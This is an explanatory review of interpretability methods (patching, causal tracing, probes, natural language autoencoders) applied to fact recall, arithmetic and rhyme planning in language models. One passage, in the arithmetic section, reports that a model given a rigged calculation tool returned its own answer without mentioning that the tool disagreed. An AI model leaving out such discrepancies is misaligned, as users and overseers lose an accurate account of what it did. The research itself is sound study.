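Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them. The feed-forward blocks still recompute, so a "direct" route in this procedure may pass through those blocks. If the receiver is the final activation, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the answer.

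*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any set of routes, which allows a stricter test of a proposed explanation. A researcher who believes that three routes produce an answer can corrupt every other route and check whether the model still gives that answer. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring two routes is enough to bring back "Prize", but the model needs three intact routes to keep giving "Prize" in the stricter test.

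### Tracing where a fact comes from

The best-known patching study, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), examines how GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, recalls facts. It uses 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", followed by "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the subject's tokens as these entered the model, instead of writing a second prompt. This cut the average probability of the right word from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one original activation at a time, a method they called causal tracing.

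As expected, restoring late activations at the last position worked well, but restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token also had strong effects. Restoring that token's activation at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had removed. The architecture does not guarantee this peak for subjects of several tokens. The noise covers the whole name, so restoring one token before the first layer restores only part of the name. By the middle layers, the last token could have collected information from the others.

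To find which parts of the layers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points and attention outputs 1.6. They then restored an activation while holding later feed-forward outputs at that position in their corrupted state. This removed the effect of early activations but changed the effect of later ones little. Holding attention outputs in their corrupted state did not produce this difference between early and later activations.

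Based on causal tracing results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward blocks look up facts at the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then inserted new facts by editing a single feed-forward block, although Hase and colleagues later questioned whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit.

Later experiments weakened the case for a narrow band of layers. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a swap of subjects, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, the clear peak near layer 16 largely disappeared. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swaps. Restoring several layers together also exaggerated the peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint effect was respectively 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

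Noise may also break the mechanism researchers want to measure. In the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda restored a group of heads that help the name movers choose the right name. With swapped names, this brought back the whole logit difference, with an effect of 1.04. With noise, the effect was only 0.49, and the name movers' attention stayed abnormal. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping also gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever possible because the model then processes ordinary text, but they don't conclude that all findings from noise are wrong.

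The result also varies between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated the tracing experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar early feed-forward effects, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the strongest effects came from early attention. The DeepSeek model in their main results is a distilled version of Qwen, so it adds little independent evidence.

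In those same models, restoring early attention helped a lot, but corrupting it did little harm. Choe and colleagues think their corruption method failed to suppress attention properly. When they instead set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero, attention again appeared more important than the feed-forward blocks. They may be right, but the models could also have two routes to the same fact, in which case restoring one would help and corrupting it would do little.

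Later evidence supports the broad sequence better than the exact location. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) also found that feed-forward blocks first add information about the subject and attention later extracts the requested attribute. But it found that attention heads themselves often store links between subjects and attributes. When they do, part of the recall happens during extraction, so the model can't be retrieving the whole fact in a single feed-forward layer.

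### One prompt's question with another prompt's story

With better-chosen prompts, patching can also show what kind of information an activation contains. Variengien and Winsor (2025) did this in *Look Before You Leap* for tasks where the model must find an answer in the text it has just read. They used 15 datasets and 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about the story.

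Suppose the donor prompt tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city. The recipient prompt tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. If we copy the donor's activation at the last position into the recipient run, there are three informative outcomes:

- "Bob" means that the patch had no effect on the answer.
- "Valencia" means that the patch carried over the donor's answer.
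- "Paris" means that the patch carried over the donor's question, which the later layers then answered from the recipient's story.

In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor found all three outcomes at different depths. Patches before layer 13 had no effect. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question from the recipient's story as accurately as it answered ordinary prompts. From layer 27 onward, it mostly gave the donor's answer. So the last position's activation at layer 16 determined which question the model answered, but did not yet determine the answer.

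Using the same story in both prompts would have hidden this. If both stories had been about Christopher in Valencia and only the questions had differed, the patch at layer 16 would have produced "Valencia", the donor's answer. A researcher could easily have concluded that the answer was already present at layer 16, which is eleven layers too early.

The jump at layer 15 probably doesn't show when the model processed the question. Variengien and Winsor think much of this processing happens at the question's own tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last position. They also set arbitrary cut-offs for the layers where patching has no effect and the layers where it transfers the answer, both based on one answer reaching 80% of its normal probability.

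The mixed answer reached at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer in 98 of the 106 combinations of model and task. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models. The mixed answer also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patch wasn't just copying the wording or layout. Every request asked for a single attribute, and the study included only tasks that a model could already solve with more than 70% accuracy.

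Patching can create combinations of activations that no real prompt would produce. To check for this, the researchers wrote a normal prompt containing the recipient's story and the donor's question. In Pythia-2.8b, the later components' attention patterns and direct effects on the answer differed by less than 12% between this prompt and the patched run. This makes it much more likely that the patch triggered the model's usual way of finding answers.

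The division between question and answer did not hold for individual heads. Some helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. The model can therefore retrieve answers at the same stage across prompts while using different components.

### Edits guided by a probe

A probe allows a narrower edit than patching a whole activation, because researchers can change only the directions that predict one particular property.

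*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called AlterRep and tests it on BERT, a family of models that fill in missing words. In "The skater the officers love [MASK] happy", the missing verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". If the model wrongly treated the verb as part of the clause "the officers love", it should favour "are".

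They first trained a series of linear classifiers to distinguish words inside such clauses from words outside them. This gave eight perpendicular directions. If each direction w has length 1 and n is the part of the activation h that lies outside all eight, the two edited activations are:

inside = n + α Σ |w·h| w

outside = n − α Σ |w·h| w

The edit gives every component the sign for "inside" or "outside" and multiplies its size by α = 4. A component of −0.5 therefore becomes 2 in the "inside" version and −2 in the "outside" version. All the training sentences used past-tense verbs so that the directions wouldn't simply encode whether a verb was singular or plural.

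Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer of the BERT models, but only edits in the middle layers changed the choice between "is" and "are" as English grammar predicts. A researcher who picked the first layer with a strong probe signal would have chosen one where the model did not yet use the information this way. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, which suggests a fairly general representation.

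Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used an edit that also works with nonlinear probes. They adjusted a normal activation by gradient descent to move the probe's output towards a chosen reading of the sentence, then passed the edited activation through the remaining layers.

Tucker and colleagues used sentences with two valid readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the missing word can be "were" if she saw both fall, or "was" if the dog's fall is a separate event. In a BERT model trained to fill in missing words, the edits shifted predictions towards the word that fitted the chosen reading. In a version trained to answer questions, probes also recovered sentence structure well, but they found no evidence that the model used it.

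A successful probe-guided edit is more informative about what the model uses than a successful patch of the whole activation. A failed edit is harder to interpret, because the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use, or the model may get the same property from directions that the edit left unchanged. Large edits have the same problem as noise, since multiplying a component by four can produce an activation unlike any that the model normally computes.

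## Do the two methods name the same layer in arithmetic?

Arithmetic is a good place to compare probes with patches because researchers know the right answer and every intermediate value in advance. In two recent cases, the methods disagreed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a 28-layer open model from Alibaba, a linear probe detected signs of a product many layers before patching could change it. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained a small transformer on a single calculation and found a deeper mismatch, in which probes recovered intermediate results at a token position that passed something much simpler to the output.

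The evidence on Qwen is informal. In 2026, a forum user described about a week of experiments on how the model multiplies, and Joshua Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied with his own patching results. None of this work has been peer reviewed, the two may not have used the same prompts, and most of the figures have no error estimates. But it lets us compare four methods on one model and one kind of problem.

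### An autoencoder that writes English

The forum user began with a new way of reading activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in ordinary English. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

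- The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few hundred tokens. It doesn't see the text that the model was processing.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation.

Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score them by the fraction of variance explained:

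FVE = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

An FVE of 0 means doing no better than always giving the average activation, and an FVE of 1 is perfect. The Qwen version reads the activation after layer 20 and has an FVE of 0.752 on the training data, according to its Hugging Face model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*.

A high FVE doesn't show that the descriptions are true because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, FVE only compares the reconstructed activation with the original. If an activation held only the operands 7 and 24, the verbaliser could multiply them and write "168", and the reconstructor could still learn to recover roughly the right activation from such descriptions.

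Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could draw inferences beyond what an activation encodes. They also found that its descriptions made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Identifying an activation can also be very different from describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from an independent system of the same type picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

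### Four readings of one multiplication

Qwen writes the answer to 7 × 24 one digit at a time, so each digit of 168 has its own forward pass. The verbaliser described a different multiplication for each pass: 9 × 12 = 108 for the "1", 2 × 8 = 16 for the "6" and 12 × 14 = 168 for the "8". Each product has the same digit as 168 in the position Qwen was writing. Across all the problems tested, the digit in that position matched Qwen's output in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% for shuffled pairings. The three equations here are correct, but most of the verbaliser's equations were not.

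This looks like strong evidence that Qwen has its answer by layer 20. The other methods give quite different impressions:

| Method | Result in Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Names the output digit 50.8% of the time at layer 20, and is about as confident at layer 5 |
| Verbaliser | Matches the output digit 90.5% of the time at layer 20, the only layer it reads |
| Patching | Rarely produces the patched-in answer at layer 20, but takes over by layers 22 to 24 |
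| Logit lens | Has barely begun to favour the output digit by layer 24 |

If the probe's accuracy is as flat across layers as its confidence, a 50% threshold would place the decision at about layer 5 or earlier, while a 60% threshold would place it after layer 20. A flat line is also a reason to doubt that the probe is tracking the multiplication at all. Batson thought Qwen had probably done no active computation by layer 5. He suspected that attention had already brought over information about the operands but that the feed-forward blocks had not yet processed it.

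A linear probe can't get the exact product from copied operands, but one digit is sometimes easier to predict. Since log(ab) = log a + log b, a probe that can read the logarithm of each operand can add them to find the size of the product. If the product has three digits, its size determines the first digit.

The last digit is harder. Both 1 × 1 and 9 × 9 end in 1, while 1 × 9 and 9 × 1 end in 9. A probe that adds up one score for each operand cannot get all four right, because the advantage it gives "1" over "9", summed over the first two products, must equal the sum over the last two. So a probe could do well on first digits and badly on last digits, and be right about half the time, before the model has multiplied anything. Reporting the probe's accuracy separately for each digit would be a simple test of this explanation.

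The results also depend on the type of probe. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used probes to predict a model's answers from its activations at the equals sign. A linear probe did poorly at every layer, while logistic, circular and small neural-network probes did well in the deeper layers.

### What the patches add

Batson ran Qwen on prompts of the form "For example, 7x24=168" and saved the activations at the equals sign and the digits of the answer. He then patched new activations into the corresponding positions, using three schemes:

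- **Digit average:** the average activation over all problems with a given digit in a given place, such as a 6 in second place.
- **Answer average:** the average over all problems with the same answer, such as 168.
- **Single donor:** the activations from one arbitrary problem with the desired answer.

When Batson patched layer 20, the model rarely gave the patched-in answer under all three schemes. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24 and had levelled off in every case by layer 24. The exact depth of the rise depended on the operand, the digit and the scheme.

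A single donor also supplies any copied operands, and later layers could calculate the donor's answer from those. Yet this patch fails at layer 20, which suggests that later layers still use information from other positions, most likely the recipient's own operands.

The digit average carries much less information about any particular problem. For example, 7 × 24 = 168 and 13 × 20 = 260 both have 6 as their second digit. Averaging over many such problems blurs the operands but keeps what the problems have in common, which is mainly the digit. When this patch works at layer 24, the later layers are probably using the digit itself. The evidence is weaker for first digits, because products that begin with 9 tend to have larger operands than products of the same length that begin with 1.

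Batson prefers to estimate what a model has computed by patching, because the model's own later layers must be able to use the patched-in state. To contrast this with probes, he pointed to experiments by Ravichander and colleagues.

But a failed patch at layer 20 doesn't prove that the answer was absent there. Suppose the activation already favours 168 at that layer, and later layers calculate more support for 168 from the operands. If we patch in an activation that favours 260, the later layers will still add support for 168, which could outweigh the patch. These positions start to determine the output at layers 22 to 24, but the answer could first appear in them earlier.

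The logit lens points to a later layer than any other method. Patching had its full effect by layer 24, where the lens's readings had barely begun to change. Batson suggests that the answer may already be complete by then, but in a form that the output layer can't decode directly.

This lag affects how to interpret studies that rely on the lens. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann applied it to sums such as 306 + 136 in GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer open model. The correct result appeared around layers 35 to 40 and became much more probable in the final layer. For sums with answers below 100, it appeared as early as layer 26. The researchers also swapped attention outputs at the last position between prompts that differed in one operand or in the operator. The results suggested that layers 12 to 19 carry information from the prompt to that position.

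Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model produces correct results only in its late layers. Their attention swaps support the idea that operands arrive well before the answer becomes visible, but the Qwen comparison is a reason to doubt that the answer itself is computed so late. GPT-NeoX might calculate the sum soon after layer 20 and convert it into a form the lens can decode only much later. Patching the whole activation at the layers in between would help settle this.

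### Did the verbaliser do the multiplication?

The verbaliser matched Qwen's digit far more often than the linear probe did, and the forum user took this to mean that the verbaliser was doing some of the arithmetic itself. It may have needed to do very little arithmetic, because the right digit was among the probe's top three predictions in 90% of cases at layer 20. The two percentages also measure slightly different things, since a digit inside an invented equation counted as a match for the verbaliser, while the probe had to predict the digit directly.

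To test whether the described digit affected Qwen's output, the user edited the descriptions. For the pass that produced a "6", they changed every 6 in the description to a 7. They converted the edited text back into an activation and put it into Qwen. The output changed to the intended digit in only about 5% of cases. They also tried adding the difference between the new and original activations, multiplied by a large factor. This helped in a minority of cases but usually broke the model's output before producing the intended digit.

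The edits may have failed because layer 20 was too early. Batson's patches rarely worked there either, even though they used activations from real prompts, so a perfect edit might also have failed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering Claude Opus 4.6 with an edited description changed the output as intended about half the time, but replacing the activation with the reconstructed one had no effect. They suggest that the relevant information may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

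They also suggest that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate, a particular concern for Qwen. In another informal experiment, on competition mathematics problems, the same Qwen NLA's reconstructions were less accurate than simply using the average activation. They also barely distinguished between versions of a problem with different numbers. If the same is true of simple multiplication, changing a 6 to a 7 in the description may hardly change the reconstructed activation, and we can learn little about Qwen from the 5% success rate.

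Qwen's mistakes are more informative. In 137 forward passes that produced a wrong digit, the verbaliser indicated the same wrong digit 88 times (64%). It indicated the correct digit only once, although shuffled pairings would have produced a match about 8% of the time. A verbaliser that did the multiplication correctly itself would usually have indicated the correct digit.

These results suggest that the descriptions reflect something about how Qwen reached its answer, but they don't rule out that the verbaliser finished the calculation. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it could make the same mistakes when given the same operands. The user also didn't separate first errors from later ones. Once Qwen has written a wrong digit, that digit becomes part of its input and may affect both the rest of the answer and the description.

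In one case, a description of an early answer did agree with other evidence about what the model used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and later returned to that answer. Using gradients, the researchers estimated that features for "ends in 91", which were active while the model read the question, contributed more to its final answer than the tool's result did. This is one transcript, and the gradient method estimates causal effects without testing them directly, but it is a reason not to dismiss every early signal as a by-product.

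### A probe recovers the formula, but the output doesn't use it there

Darade and Thorat had much more control over their experiment. They trained a transformer to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and return the requested digit:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B, and digit positions count from 0 on the right. For example, to find digit 1 of 347 in base 16:

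1. Calculate B^D = 16¹ = 16.
2. Divide: 347 / 16 = 21.6875.
3. Round down to 21.
4. Take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 5.

A model that followed these steps would have to represent 16, then 21.6875, then 21, before reaching 5. Darade and Thorat looked for these intermediate values in three 10-layer models, each trained from a different random start. The models handled numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases they had not seen in training.

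Linear probes found all the values. Darade and Thorat scored them by R², the share of the variation in a quantity that the probe predicts, where 1 is perfect. They compared these scores with probes trained on the raw values of N, B and D, and with probes on the same networks before any training. The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score training closed:

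| Quantity | Best address | R² from activation | R² from N, B and D alone | Gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N / B^D, rounded down or not | D's position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | At most 33% |
| Final answer | First answer digit's position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The power appears first, the quotient next and the answer last, which matches the order of the formula. The probes also did much better than the input-only baseline. These results suggest, but do not establish, that the model calculates the quotient at D's position and sends it on to the output.

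The untrained networks make this much less convincing. If training closed at most a third of the gap and the final R² was 0.96, the untrained network must already have scored roughly 0.9 or more on the quotient. Its random weights mixed N, B and D into hundreds of features, and a linear probe could combine them to approximate the quotient. The input-only baseline didn't reveal this because it used only the three raw numbers.

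Darade and Thorat next tested what the output uses. The model writes its answer as two decimal digits, and it predicts them from two output positions. The researchers stopped these positions from reading D's position at selected layers, while leaving the rest of the attention unchanged:

| Layers at which the output cannot read D's position | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.83% |
| 0 | 99.83% |
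| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| All | 32.06% |

The model's output depended very little on D's position after the first few layers. The biggest change came from layer 1, whose attention reads the state left by layer 0. Probes decoded the quotient best at layer 2, but removing the output's access to that state and everything after it did little damage.

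Masking alone could not rule out the staged calculation. B^D was perfectly decodable after layer 0 and the quotient was already highly decodable in the early layers, so the model might have used one of those values early to compute the output. Removing a route can also put the model in an unnatural state. For these reasons, the researchers turned to patching.

At layer 1 alone, the intervention replaced the information that the output read from D's position with the corresponding information from a donor prompt that had the same N and B but a different D. The models then gave the donor prompt's answer 67.63% of the time. The rate ranged from 42.72% to 81.13% across the three models, which suggests that they do not all rely on this layer to the same extent.

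The most informative test extended this replacement to every layer and used three kinds of donor prompt. Each donor changed only one input and had a different correct answer from the recipient:

| Input that differs in the donor | Recipient's answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the recipient's problem is to find digit 1 of 347 in base 16, and the donor's is to find the same digit of 400. Dividing each number by 16 and rounding down gives quotients of 21 and 25. If the output depended on the quotient at D's position, replacing 21 with 25 there should change the answer from 5 to 9. Darade and Thorat found that donors like this never changed the answer. The model used D's position to select which digit to return, even though a probe could recover a quotient there that depended on all three inputs.

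They then searched for a small set of attention routes that could perform the task. Using about 20% of the available connections, the models still got 93.40% of answers right. Most of the information about N, B and D travelled separately to the output positions, so the model may still calculate the quotient after the inputs arrive there. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the model combines the inputs at those positions, and their conclusion covers only the route they tested.

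### From a small calculator to a large language model

The two methods may disagree in Qwen mostly because the probe detects the operands or a partial answer, which later layers turn into the answer that patching detects. In Darade and Thorat's model, probing a few layers later would not fix the error, because the quotient at D's position was not an early version of what that position supplied to the output. Probing can therefore mislead us about what a state does, as well as when the model uses it.

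The small model shows that this can happen in a trained transformer, but not how often it happens in large ones. Based on its dimensions, it has roughly 18 million parameters, compared with more than 7 billion in Qwen. It was trained on only one task, and every prompt contains the same three fields. A 5-layer version produced the same pattern, but it had the same task and kind of training, so it is weak evidence about other settings.

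A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Its attention can also draw on earlier tokens, so an intermediate value that has no effect on the next token may matter several sentences later. Large models may also have backup routes that hide the effect of replacing an intermediate value. For most questions, researchers have no formula like Darade and Thorat's from which to work out which intermediate values to look for.

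Their donor test could still work for multiplication in Qwen. Researchers could change one operand at a time, replace only what the equals sign receives from one position, and see whether the answer changes. If changes to either operand carried over to the answer through the same position, that position might be supplying a partial product. If changes to only one operand did, the position would probably be supplying just that operand, even if a probe could accurately recover the product there.

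## At which word does a model fix the rhyme of the next line?

Suppose a language model is given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and completes the couplet with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". It could have selected the rhyme word "night" at "fright", at the line break, or while writing the second line. The model is planning if it selects the word early and writes towards it, and improvising if it selects a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

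Ma and Rui used probes and patches to look for the word at which a model fixes the rhyme. They tested 14 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

### What probes find at each word

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed most of each second line and let the models write their own. For each layer and token position, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that the model would rhyme with, and tested it on the other 200.

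In the largest model of each family, the probes did well at the end of the first line, both at the rhyme word ("fright" in the example) and at the line break. They did much worse at positions in the second line, even though those are closer to the word being predicted.

As a control, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The final word of a couplet comes eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than such guessing would. So activations do not carry this signal about every future word.

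This control doesn't show that the model has chosen an ending. Few words rhyme with "fright", so a probe that can read "fright" can learn to guess "night" or "light". If attention has copied "fright" to the line break, the probe will succeed there too, just as a probe can add two copied operands. Ma and Rui acknowledge this possibility. A classifier that sees only the rhyme word would be a useful baseline. Their earliest-layer probes at the rhyme word are close to this baseline, and those probes already performed well.

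The signal at the line break was stronger in larger models. For each model, Ma and Rui subtracted the probe's accuracy at the first token of the second line from its accuracy at the line break, and took the largest difference across layers. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was clearly above zero in the largest model of each family, but not in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Taking the largest of dozens of noisy differences inflates the result, which could matter for a gap of 0.11 but is unlikely to explain one of 0.38.

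### Patching the line break

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word: fright/fear, grief/pain, bliss/joy, doom/dread and dark/night. The words in a pair have similar meanings but different rhymes. Each prompt also supplied the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that".

They patched one layer and position at a time, sampled 20 completions per pair, and counted how many rhymed with the donor's word. After one successful patch from "fear" into the "fright" prompt, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

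In Gemma-3-27B, influence over the rhyme shifts from the rhyme word to the line break about halfway through the model's 62 layers. Patching the rhyme word was highly effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and its success rate peaked at 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48 to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word worked well, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

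A patch at a single layer might fail because later layers read the original rhyme word again and overwrite the change. To deal with this, Ma and Rui also replaced the activations at all layers of a position at once:

| Model | Donor's rhyme after patching the rhyme word | Donor's rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
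| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the line break produced the donor's rhyme at most 7% of the time. The supplied words of the second line had no effect in any model.

These patches leave the original rhyme word in place, so later tokens can still attend to it directly. The near-zero results therefore show that the line break can't override "fright" in these models, but it might still have a smaller effect.

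### What the hand-off carries

Ma and Rui traced the hand-off from the rhyme word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ranked heads by how strongly the line break attended to the rhyme word. In the top three heads, 95 to 99% of the line break's attention went to the rhyme word.

Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect on the rhyme, but patching the top five produced the donor's rhyme 46% of the time. The first three may still contribute, because a count of rhymes, like any flip rate, doesn't detect an influence too small to change the word.

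With path patching, which passed on only the change that came from the rhyme word, the same five heads reached 57%. That is about 90% of the 63% that Ma and Rui got by replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, nor did patching the feed-forward blocks at the line break. Adding more heads lowered the result, to 32% with 15 heads. The 90% figure is uncertain because Ma and Rui used the same five pairs of prompts to choose the five heads and to measure their effect.

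These results show how the information reaches the line break, but not what that information is. The heads might copy the word "fear", its sound, or a candidate ending such as "appear". If they copy only the word "fear", the next line's ending is still undecided at the line break, as it was at "fear".

Later tokens can also get the information they need to rhyme from the rhyme word when the line break is unavailable. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, stopped later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well when they blocked only one, but rhymed poorly when they blocked both. "Hand-off" still fairly describes the unedited model, in which changing the rhyme word after layer 30 has little effect.

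### A planned "rabbit" in Claude

Interest in the line break began with a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They read its activations with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward blocks using millions of features, each meant to respond to one recognisable concept.

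Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at different positions in the prompt, but the final word changed only when they did so at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

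The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", dropping the comparison that had led to "rabbit". This is better evidence of planning than Ma and Rui's patches because it involves a particular word and shows the model preparing for it. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because neither the model nor the transcoder is public.

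### Where the other studies agree

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models at one layer and one token from one rhyme family to another, such as from words ending in "-ing" to words ending in "-ight".

Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, so the two studies are consistent. When Ma and Rui repeated their comparison using steering vectors, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the intended rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases, but steering there still had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The choice between patching and steering therefore doesn't explain why the models differ.

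In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of a couplet's first line, they found features for the rhyme sound. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the rhyme features become active in the second line too. When they replaced the original rhyme features with those from another couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any edit, Qwen3-14B rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time.

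This fits Ma and Rui's results for Qwen3. The model stores the sound at the end of the first line and retrieves it when it needs a rhyme, without first moving the sound to the line break.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Claude result on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding features for a chosen word affected the output mostly when they were added at the last token before the rhyme, where random features were also most effective at promoting their own words. Adding the chosen word's features at the line break made it the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme unchanged.

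Jacopin selected features by the words they directly promote, so the search could have missed a feature that represents a plan. A further test avoided this problem by patching the whole activation at the line break in every layer. The donor's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin considers this a limit on how far the Claude result generalises, and doesn't claim to have refuted that result.

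### Why only some models use the line break

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma-2-9B responds at the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it either. Gemma-3 gives the comma and the line break separate tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models show no hand-off. Some combination of size, architecture and training may be responsible, but none of these studies varied one while holding the others fixed.

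The studies disagree more about whether the open models write towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then asked each model to fill in that word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines about similar topics may favour similar endings, so this could happen without planning. Steering is a better test because it changes the intended rhyme while keeping the first line the same. Given steered lines, the models chose a word from the new rhyme family at close to the normal rate. Gemma-2-9B originally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

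Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind in Qwen3. While still steering the model towards the new rhyme, they had it complete both the original line and the line it had written under steering. It reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences between the tests. With the first line removed and steering switched off, even wording that only slightly favours a rhyme can affect the last word. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model was already strongly pushed towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small effect of the wording. The results are compatible if the wording of Qwen3's lines favours a rhyme but the model didn't build the lines around a particular word.

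### A rhyme family or a particular word

Ma and Rui counted any word in the donor's rhyme family as a success, so their patches can't show whether Gemma-3-27B had fixed the word "appear" or only an ending that rhymes with "fear". Maar and colleagues tested this by steering the last word between "night" and "light", which belong to the same family. Using one prompt and steering at the line break, they could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. This was less effective than steering between rhyme families, so these models may fix the sound before the word.

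Maar and colleagues print four of Gemma-2-9B's continuations of the same prompt, in which the first line ends in "brick". Three end in "trick" and one in "stick". The activation at the line break was the same each time, so it did not determine the final word by itself. The words sampled in the second line also mattered.

Larger models may choose particular words earlier. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B relied on features for rhyme sounds in most couplets, but in a minority it used a feature for a specific word shortly before writing that word. For instance, a feature for "night" could be active before the phrase "in the night". This is planning only a few words ahead, whereas the "rabbit" features in Claude were active before the line began.

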